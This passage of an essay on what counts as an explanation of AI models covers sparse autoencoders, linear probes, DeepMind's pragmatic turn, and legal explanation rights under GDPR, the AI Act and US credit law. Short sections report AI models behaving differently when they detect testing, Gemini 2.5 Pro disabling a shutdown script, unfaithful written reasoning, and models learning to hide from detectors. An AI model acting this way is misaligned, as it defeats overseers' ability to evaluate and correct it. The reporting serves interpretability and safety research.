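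Even de Regt's fixed requirements may be too weak. A reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a just-so story, invented to fit the known facts, could be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the evidence. A label for a component of a sparse autoencoder can have the same fault, because its writer chose it to fit the examples she had. So the label also has to predict something about examples she hasn't seen.

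Strict standards can turn out to be mistaken too. Lord Kelvin held that we understand a subject in physics if we can make a mechanical model of it. In *Kelvin's dictum revived*, de Regt writes that this view had wide support in the nineteenth century, until quantum theory showed that it could not hold everywhere. Someone who insists on a step-by-step mechanism for everything a neural network does could be making Kelvin's mistake. But physicists dropped his demand after a theory succeeded without meeting it, not merely because mechanical models were hard to build.

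### Carnap on replacing a vague concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described in 1950 how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, a process he called explication. He thought such a replacement could be more or less satisfactory but not true or false, and he gave four requirements for a good one:

- It is similar to the old concept, so that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one.
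- It is exact, with rules for its use that connect it to other scientific concepts.
- It is fruitful, meaning that scientists can state many general laws with it.
- It is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

One of Carnap's examples is "fish". People once used the word for animals that live in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, because they could say much more that was true of every animal in the narrower group. The new concept was less similar to the old one but more fruitful.

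Suppose we replace "explanation" with "a list of the input features that contributed to the output". The new concept is simple, and we can make it exact by naming an algorithm. It is less similar to the old concept, since an applicant who asks why the bank refused her usually wants more than a list. If the lists are SHAP scores, it isn't very fruitful either, because two models can produce the same scores for an applicant and respond in opposite ways to a small rise in her pay. Woodward's concept of explanation is more fruitful, since any explanation that satisfies it lets us work out what would happen in at least some other cases.

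Carnap doesn't specify how much similarity to the original concept a definition may lose in return for a gain in fruitfulness. Researchers can also promise that a definition will prove fruitful later, which nobody can check at the time.

### How thermometers corrected the idea of temperature

Carnap's requirements apply to a finished replacement. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists can develop one without a reliable standard to start from. For example, to check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they need to know the temperature, which requires a thermometer they already trust.

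People first judged temperature by touch. They accepted early instruments that showed whether something was getting hotter or colder, without numbers, because these mostly agreed with touch. Then they used the instruments to correct touch. For example, if you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives a single reading, and we can explain the disagreement by the temperature each hand had got used to.

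Scientists needed fixed points to put numbers on a temperature scale. They first used boiling water, but its temperature varied with the vessel, so they switched to the steam above it, which was steadier. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault looked for the best thermometer fluid without assuming that any thermometer was right. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air. Later, Kelvin defined temperature through the theory of heat, and physicists used his definition to correct even air thermometers.

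Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage starts from a standard that people know is imperfect and uses it to build a better one. The process is not circular because the instruments could fail along the way, as mercury thermometers did.

Researchers who study neural networks have a similar problem, since nobody has the correct explanation to compare theirs with. They can apply Regnault's test, a form of the consistency check that Schuster and Boge propose, by training several sparse autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points and checking whether the components match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists instability between such runs among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. This instability shows that at least some of the results depend on the starting point.

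### Telling progress from retreat

These cases suggest three conditions that a revised criterion should meet before we call the revision progress:

- Existing methods can still fail the new criterion.
- The people who propose it can account for the old failures, by explaining either why the methods failed or why the old demand was mistaken.
- They name any goal that they have given up.

| Revision | Can existing methods fail? | Are the old failures accounted for? | Is the lost goal named? |
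|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a law of gravity without contact | Yes, if the planets move differently | Yes, Newton argued that swirling matter would not carry planets along their observed paths | Yes, Newton wrote that he had not found gravity's cause and would not invent one |
| Measuring temperature with instruments instead of by touch | Yes, mercury failed Regnault's test | Yes, hands adapt to heat and cold | Yes, a thermometer doesn't tell us how warm something feels |
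| Defining an explanation as whatever list the software produces | No | No | No |

The first condition addresses circularity. The second matters because a new criterion that methods can fail may still be easier than the old one, and chosen to hide an embarrassing result. The third lets other people keep pursuing the old goal and keeps readers from mistaking success at the new task for success at the old one.

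The three conditions show whether a researcher has changed the standard honestly and in a way that others can check. They don't guarantee that the revision is wise, because she could openly abandon an important goal for a trivial one and still meet all three.

### What sparse autoencoders achieved

We can apply these conditions to a current case, mechanistic interpretability. The field's original aim was very demanding. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as reverse-engineering what networks have learned into "human-understandable algorithms and concepts". Google DeepMind's interpretability team has described its earlier goal as complete reverse-engineering.

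One obstacle is that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would separate these and provide a readable description of any internal activity. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, researchers used one to find a component for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its activity, the model kept producing text about the bridge. Others found components that were active when a prompt named a person or thing the model had facts about. By altering these components, they could make the model invent answers about unfamiliar names or say "I don't know" to easy questions.

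These results don't show that the components are the basic units of the network's computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that a second autoencoder, trained on the components of the first, could often break one component into several. One for Einstein, for example, divided into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. The paper also found that making the autoencoder larger did not reliably improve how well the best single component could identify a known property of a text, such as its language.

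### Where simpler methods did better

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for something other than interpretability. They used the internal activity of a language model, Gemma 2 9B, to detect prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different collections. The test prompts included unfamiliar tricks for disguising a harmful request and harmless requests that mention harmful things.

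The simplest detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. It scored 0.999 on the new prompts. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Detectors based on sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probe. One that used a single component couldn't fit even the training prompts. One with about 20 components fitted those prompts but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones. The team had predicted the opposite, because they expected a few meaningful components to pick up fewer accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

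This is partly because the autoencoders lost information. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they tried five standard methods and kept the one that did best on a set of validation examples. They then repeated the selection with detectors based on sparse autoencoders added to the options. They selected one of these detectors on 14 tasks, and the average score on fresh examples fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because a method sometimes looks better on the validation examples than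 it really is.

Kantamneni and colleagues thought sparse autoencoders might help more when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. On average, the autoencoders did not help in any of these conditions. The researchers tested only one kind of task, and they say that sparse autoencoders may be useful for others.

Smith and colleagues did find one use for sparse autoencoders, which was finding a flaw in the training data. Among the components that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by spotting punctuation. The researchers removed this difference before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe and so made the test slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler tools to find similar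 faults in datasets.

After these results, the DeepMind team deprioritised what it called "fundamental SAE research", work on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It kept the autoencoders as a tool and did not announce that it was giving up mechanistic interpretability.

The same report contains a small revision that meets all three conditions. The usual interpretability score for an autoencoder is an average over all its components. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 components each respond to a specific pair of words and are rarely active, while the other 100 make no sense but account for 80% of all the activity. The usual score would be 99%, although most of the activity would be unintelligible. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting a score that weights each component by how often it is active, which would be 20% here. An autoencoder can do badly on the new score, the example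 shows why the old one misled people, and researchers lose nothing because they can still report both.

### DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

Later in 2025, the Google DeepMind team made a much larger change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replaces the goal of completely reverse-engineering models with the goal of solving problems that would help make very capable AI safe. Researchers can't yet study those future systems, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the real goal. For instance, one group trains a hidden aim into a model, and another group tries to work out what it is.

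The team's main regret about sparse autoencoders is the measure it used. For much of 2024 it tried to reconstruct a model's activity more accurately with the same number of active components. Nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what reducing it would allow people to do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which accompanied the study of 113 tasks, similarly warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

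The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as rewording a prompt or training a linear probe, and to develop more elaborate ones only if these fail. Its leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, apparently because the model often detected that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference in internal activity between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. This made the model less likely to treat a scenario as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

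This result is an incomplete explanation. The subtraction might have removed something else that normally restrains the model's behaviour, or added something that caused bad behaviour. DeepMind considers this unlikely but says researchers need to rule it out.

Existing methods can fail the new criterion, as sparse autoencoders did. DeepMind also names the goal it has dropped and, in reply to an objection, acknowledges that it is giving up "in a strictly technical sense."

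Researchers can only partly explain the old failures. DeepMind mentions self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch one off, which hides what that part was doing. It also says that the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders shows no sign of disappearing. But Smith and colleagues could not tell why their detectors had done badly. The autoencoders might have missed the right concepts, or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of concepts at all. Only the second explanation would count against the aim itself rather than the tool.

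DeepMind's pivot openly changed its goal, but it doesn't give us a better criterion for explanation. DeepMind would judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on practical tasks. A subtraction that nobody fully understands can score well by that measure, even though a complete and correct account of a network would score nothing until somebody found a use for it. Judging work this way is reasonable for a team that wants to prevent harm, as long as nobody takes a high score to mean that we understand the model.

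One commenter on the post objected that Newton could not have said how mechanics would change the world before he invented it, and that he would have worked on something else if he had been required to show results within ten years. DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but argues that many already do because they enjoy it, and that one more researcher would probably achieve more by working on a practical task.

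### Whether the aim was misguided

Some critics think reverse-engineering was the wrong aim from the start. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that when a system has a huge number of weakly connected parts, scientists learn more by studying its large-scale patterns. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule. They also point out that psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contribution of each neuron.

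They also argue that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. That is a compression of more than a billion to one. If such compression were possible, they suggest, we could probably have built a much smaller model to begin with. Compression also tends to remove unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

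This argument works well against a short explanation of everything a model does, but less well against reverse-engineering itself. No programmer can keep a whole operating system in mind, but programmers understand one by dividing it into parts and studying the part they need. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that nobody has shown that networks divide this way, and they do say it is only an assumption that processes people can grasp exist.

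Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, describing the returns on a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be responsible, but these worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Other researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text.

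That judgement is too harsh if we count partial results, such as identifying components that affect whether a model invents answers. Their article also opens by claiming that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability. At that time the team had deprioritised only basic research on sparse autoencoders, as the article says further down. The team's later change of direction was closer to what the opening claim described.

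Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. But a pattern for honesty is also a summary of a very large model, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about unusual cases applies to it. Researchers have to show by experiment that the pattern still works in those cases.

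### The case for keeping the aim

Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should keep trying to fully understand networks. He compares the alternatives to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger shows what the program is doing. He also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will stop working on a new kind of model.

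Gao concedes that nobody has an exact definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress. They can replace part of a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time.

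This is close to Chang's account of the thermometer. The weaker tests serve as a working standard that everyone can see isn't final. Continuing to report the zeros also makes researchers less likely to forget their original goal. Gao recognises that researchers have little reason to adopt a stricter test if it only makes their results look no better than earlier ones, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

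As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task. In 2022 researchers described a circuit with more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Gao's group has since explained tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To test a circuit, they replace the activity of each component outside it with that component's average over all the training text, then check that the model can still do the task. The earlier work averaged only over text for the task it studied, which is an easier test.

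However, the group got these results by training new models with very few connections, while the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. Gao expects researchers could extend the technique to existing models, but until they do, the comparison partly reflects a change in the kind of model being explained.

A commenter questioned whether Gao's aim makes sense, since even a perfect answer to a single question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that might change the answer. If Gao would accept well-supported but imperfect answers, the commenter didn't see how his programme differed from the pragmatic one.

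Gao's and DeepMind's tests still differ in what they count as failure. Gao's penalise an explanation for any part of the model's behaviour it doesn't reproduce, whether or not anyone has a use for that part, while DeepMind's penalise a method for failing at a task. Another commenter pointed out that this might matter if developers train a model until a simple detector stops raising alarms. The model may then learn to hide what the detector measures, and a fuller understanding might reveal this when the detector can't.

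### Directions and the tools for finding them

The linear probe, the sparse autoencoder and the subtraction used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 all depend on the linear representation hypothesis. We can treat the activity of a network layer with 1,000 units as a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. The hypothesis is that the network represents a feature, such as whether a text is in French, as a direction in this space. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

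The hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions is attractive because directions are easy to find and manipulate. That also makes it a good test of the charge that researchers look only where their tools work. If they use only tools designed to find directions, they will find directions whether or not the network mostly works that way.

The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all features as directions, and the weak version is that they represent some features this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect several counterexamples to the strong version:

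- GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two language models, represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles.
- Three other language models represent the numbers in two-digit sums as a spiral.
- Some older networks for processing sequences represent positions by concentric shells, so that the distance from the centre matters and not only the direction.

The circle shows how a search for directions can succeed and still miss how the days are related. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle and we measure how far each lies in Monday's direction, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. A probe that fires above 0.8 identifies Monday perfectly, and we could build six more for the other days. A researcher who then reported seven separate features, each with a clear label, would have missed the order of the days. She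 would also have missed that the network could compute which day comes two days after Monday simply by moving two-sevenths of the way around the circle.

Tools based on directions can still reveal such shapes, though. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping related components of sparse autoencoders and looking at each group as a whole, so a tool built on the assumption helped them find where that assumption fails.

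None of these counterexamples refutes the weak version, and Lee and colleagues think this is a problem. Whenever somebody finds a feature that isn't a direction, a defender can say that it wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that each claim specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Let *h*(*x*) be the layer's activity for an input *x*, and *y*(*x*) the correct value of the feature. The network represents the feature linearly if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* such that *Wh*(*x*) + *b* predicts *y*(*x*) with an average error no greater than a limit set in advance.

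Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they treat the claim that the network uses this information as a separate one, which researchers can test only by altering the activity.

An experiment on the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a network on game records, then used linear probes to read from its activity which squares held black or white stones. The probes were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers probed instead for whether each stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99% in one middle layer.

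This revision counts as progress, even though the researchers might be suspected of changing the question to get a better answer. The new probes could have failed too, and the new question explains the old result. The players take turns, so a black stone belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. If the network represents "mine" and "yours", the direction that corresponds to "black" reverses with every move, and no single linear probe can track colour across moves. The revision also loses no information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other.

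Much other work on directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis without testing it. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" had appeared in 612 papers by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Lee and colleagues sorted some of these papers by how they use the hypothesis. Nearly 40 rely on it to justify a linear method, while six report counterexamples. Researchers often use results about one layer or feature to justify applying a method to another. For example, the mathematical arguments for linear representations concern a network's last layer, but in experiments the clearest linear representations appear in the middle layers.

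These figures support a moderate version of the streetlight charge. Linear tools often work, as the score of 0.999 for harmful prompts shows. Researchers sometimes choose a linear probe not just for convenience but because a more flexible one might compute the answer itself from raw information in the network. But if they never try a nonlinear method, they can't know whether it would have found more. The charge is strongest where researchers treat a linear tool's success on one feature as evidence of how the whole network works.

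### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the easiest way to explain an answer. Google DeepMind's researchers began this way when they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, which supported the explanation. The same change did not always work on some of OpenAI's Codex models. Written reasoning can also omit what determined the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and selecting the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7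 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and these figures don't show how faithful a newer model's reasoning is, so a standard that accepts written reasoning as an explanation would require a new measurement for each model. DeepMind's researchers did not rely on the reasoning being faithful, because they treated what they read only as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the prompt.

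## What the law demands when methods fall short

Legislators and courts decide what explanation a bank owes an applicant it has refused, so the bank can't change that standard just by announcing it, as a research team can with its own goal. They have had to write rules for models that even the companies using them may be unable to explain.

### The right to an explanation in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has special rules for decisions that a company makes entirely by automated processing and that seriously affect someone. Under Article 15(1)(h), that person can ask the company for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the regulation doesn't define. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the regulation's introduction. The introduction guides interpretation but isn't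 binding by itself.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it did not. On their reading, a company had to give only a general overview of its system, which could be much the same for every customer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that reading eight years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

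In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency owed her a better answer. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more. CK challenged this in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see other scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

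The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required. The judges held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation", and they described what it must be like:

- It must set out the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.
- It must let her understand which of her personal data the company used.
- It must be concise, easy to find and in plain language.

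Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the law, because most people couldn't follow either. A bank that sent an applicant its model's few million weights would therefore not comply, even though Erasmus and colleagues would count those weights as part of an explanation. A letter that falsely blamed her postcode wouldn't comply either, because the bank must explain the principles it actually applied to her.

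Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court may still let the company withhold its formula from the applicant. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. The CJEU also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

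### What the judges relied on

The judges interpreted "meaningful" without asking what explanation methods can deliver. They compared translations of the word, which emphasise usefulness in Dutch and importance in Spanish, and concluded that the meanings complement one another. They then looked at the surrounding provisions, official guidelines and the purpose of the right. They reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand why the company made it. The only technical evidence in the judgment is the expert's list, which concerned what the agency should hand over, not what any software could explain.

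The standard therefore doesn't depend on current methods, since the judges would have had the same reasons for it if LIME and SHAP had never existed. They also said that a system's complexity doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to explain it, so companies, at least, can't argue that explanation isn't feasible. The judges did not say what a company should do if nobody can explain its model, but the company could still decline to use it.

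An explanation must describe what the company actually did, but it must also be concise, so it has to leave a lot out. The CJEU said the Vienna court could find sufficient a short explanation in which the agency told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

This suggestion may not fit the rest of the judgment. "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" gives one alternative result, and someone could know it without knowing any principle the bank applied. "How far a change would have led to a different result" might mean more, perhaps a description of how the result varies as income rises, which would come close to the generalization Woodward requires. The Vienna court has to decide which meaning applies in CK's case.

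### A duty that leaves the model closed

The suggestion resembles the proposal that Wachter and colleagues made in 2017. They turned out to be wrong about whether the right existed, but the judges accepted something close to their account of how a company could satisfy it.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" proposed that companies give people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. These explanations would be modest, but the duty to give them would cover many more decisions than the GDPR does. A company would have to explain favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, even if a person took part in the decision and even if its effects were minor.

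Wachter and colleagues argued partly that a stricter duty might be impossible to meet. They doubted that anyone could give a layperson meaningful information about the internal logic of a modern network, which can have more than ten million parameters, when people can keep about seven items in mind at once. They also warned that a law requiring such information could rule out many standard methods. Software can easily find counterfactuals for the same models. Counterfactuals also reveal little about the algorithm and nothing about other customers, so a company has less reason to resist providing them.

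Counterfactuals can expose discrimination too. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then asked what would have had to be different for each of five students to get an average prediction. Three needed only a different exam score, but the other two also needed to be white, so they would have had good grounds for a complaint.

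One drawback of this modesty is that a true counterfactual can leave out a route to approval that the applicant would find easier, as the loan example showed. The company also chooses which changes its software may consider. A bank could exclude race on the reasonable ground that applicants can't change it, but then its letters would never show when race had affected a decision.

Another problem comes from changing one fact while holding the others fixed. Suppose an applicant moves to a better-paid job to reach £45,000. She will then have spent less time in her current job, and the model may count that against her. To allow for this, a bank would need a causal model of how facts about people affect one another. Wachter and colleagues think such a model would be too hard to build and explain to the public. They correctly point out that an applicant doesn't need one to look for errors in her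 file, but she does need one to plan her next application. The explanation may also no longer apply if the bank replaces the model before she applies again.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the duty between the company that develops a high-risk system and the company that uses it, called the deployer. Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions and to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. When a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 86 gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this right can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision based on a model's score.

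*EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide for deployers, notes that the developer doesn't answer requests from the people affected but is responsible for giving the deployer the information needed to construct an explanation. But under Article 13, the instructions have to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". A bank could therefore owe an applicant an explanation even though the system it bought offers little help in writing one.

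Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, high-risk obligations will now apply from December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review places credit assessment in the earlier group, so Article 13 will apply to a bank's lending model from 2 December 2027.

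It is less clear whether Article 86 has any practical effect yet. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Union has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that its model won't legally be high-risk until December 2027, and that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then. For now, a refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR, provided that the decision was fully automated.

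### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that her score was too low.

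The standard is independent of modern explanation software, but it leaves lenders some choice. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of selecting the reasons from a points-based score. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified. Another is to compare her with all applicants. Here is an invented case in which the two comparisons disagree:

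| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 32 |
| Debt | 15 | 25 | 18 |
| Savings | 10 | 14 | 16 |

The applicant did worst on debt when compared with people who just qualified (10 points behind) and worst on income when compared with all applicants (12 points behind), so the lender could truthfully give either as the main reason. Shapley values have the same weakness because they also depend on the baseline, but here everyone can at least see how the points add up.

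In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, took the position in Circular 2022-03 that the duty to give specific reasons applies however complex a lender's algorithm is. It added that lenders can't defend themselves by saying they don't understand their own models. The CJEU took a similar view three years later.

The bureau has since withdrawn the circular, which is listed on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The Federal Register notice, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), took effect on 12 May 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that the bureau is continuing its review and that the withdrawal of the 67 documents is "not necessarily final". America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn!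 Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's decision that it should not enforce or otherwise rely on them.

The withdrawal didn't repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons. A court could still conclude from the wording of the law that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. But the regulator is no longer publicly committed to that view.

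### Babic and Cohen on getting something else

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that laws requiring explanations of black boxes don't deliver what they promise. People expect to learn the reasons for a decision, but the software reports factors from a surrogate model, which only approximates the black box. Canada's Bill C-27, which lapsed in 2025, would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". But a factor that appears only in the surrogate didn't lead to the prediction.

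Babic and Cohen think it is reasonable to tolerate judges who are sincerely wrong about their motives, because nobody can fully know their own motives. But developers don't have the same excuse, because they can build models whose real reasons can be inspected.

Their example is an imaginary law school that admits applicants by a published rule. It divides the entrance exam score by 100 and the undergraduate grade average by 2, adds the results, and admits anyone whose total exceeds 3.5. Someone with an exam score of 175 and an average of 3.8 has a total of 1.75 + 1.9 = 3.65, so she gets in. Someone with a perfect average of 4.0 knows she needs more than 150 on the exam. The rule is the reason for every decision, and applicants can plan around it.

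Like the prisoner who challenges a tool over her heritage, people may blame a system for something it didn't do. Babic and Cohen imagine a patient whom an algorithm ranks low for a kidney transplant. If an explanation tool names gender as an important factor, campaigners may condemn the algorithm as sexist even though only the surrogate used gender.

Babic and Cohen still propose that legislators adopt a presumption against black boxes rather than a general ban. A developer should use an interpretable model unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. They accept that simple rules become unusable with thousands of inputs, that an interpretable model may sometimes be less accurate, and that a general ban could hold back useful technology. For allocating scarce organs and for criminal justice, they think requiring interpretability may be wise even if it reduces accuracy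 somewhat.

They define explainable AI as the use of surrogate models, and their argument against those is strong. It is weaker against a counterfactual that the bank has checked on the model itself, because that involves no second model.

### Whether a modest duty protects people better

Some researchers doubt that a strict duty to explain can work in practice. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) observe in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that, on a cautious reading, European and American policy makes explainability central to compliance, even though it remains technically hard to achieve. O'Shaughnessy (2023) uses case studies of regulation to argue that explanation techniques are often too complex, uncertain or restricted for policymakers to use.

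Supporters of a modest duty can argue that a strict one would leave people worse off, because companies that can't meet it may send customers something that only looks like an explanation. Suppose banks have wrongly refused 1,000 applicants. A full and honest account would let 80% of them spot the mistake, and a counterfactual would let 30% do so. If the banks respond to the strict duty by sending full accounts to only 20% of the applicants and empty letters to the rest, it helps 160 people. If they respond to the modest duty by sending counterfactuals to 90%, it helps 270. With these invented figures, the strict duty helps more people only if more than about 34% of applicants get the full account.

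CK's case gives this argument some support. She won a final ruling in 2019, but in 2025 judges were still deciding what the agency had to tell her. Few people would persist that long over a contract worth €10 a month. If the law had required the agency to name one change that would have reversed the refusal, the two sides would have had much less to argue about.

But the rate of compliance can change. A strict duty gives a bank that can't explain its network a reason to replace it with a model it can explain. The bank loses that reason under a modest duty, because it can produce counterfactuals for almost any model. The example also assumes that counterfactuals can reveal the mistakes to some people. If the bank has learned to leave race out of its letters, they could reveal almost none of the mistakes that involve race.

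Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, would rely less on explanations of either kind. She argues that people want explanations for reasons that require something difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. This might protect applicants as a group quite well, but it would not tell a particular applicant whether the bank had made a mistake about her.

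### Whether anyone would notice a violation

Companies can safely ignore a duty if nobody can tell when they have broken it. The proposals differ a good deal in this respect:

| What the company must do | How to catch a false answer | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Name a change that reverses the decision | Run the model with that change | A true answer that hides an easier route or a sensitive input |
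| Give the principal reasons | Recalculate them, if the scoring method is readable | A convenient choice of comparison group |
| Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | Compare the account with the model's rules, if people can read them | A plausible but wrong account of a neural network |
| Use an interpretable model unless an opaque one is more suitable | Inspect the model and compare its accuracy with alternatives | A half-hearted search for an interpretable model |

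The modest duty, to name a change that would have reversed the refusal, is the easiest to enforce. Suppose 5% of a bank's letters name a change that wouldn't have. An inspector who picks 60 letters at random and reruns the model with the change each one names has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false letter, without needing to understand how the model works.

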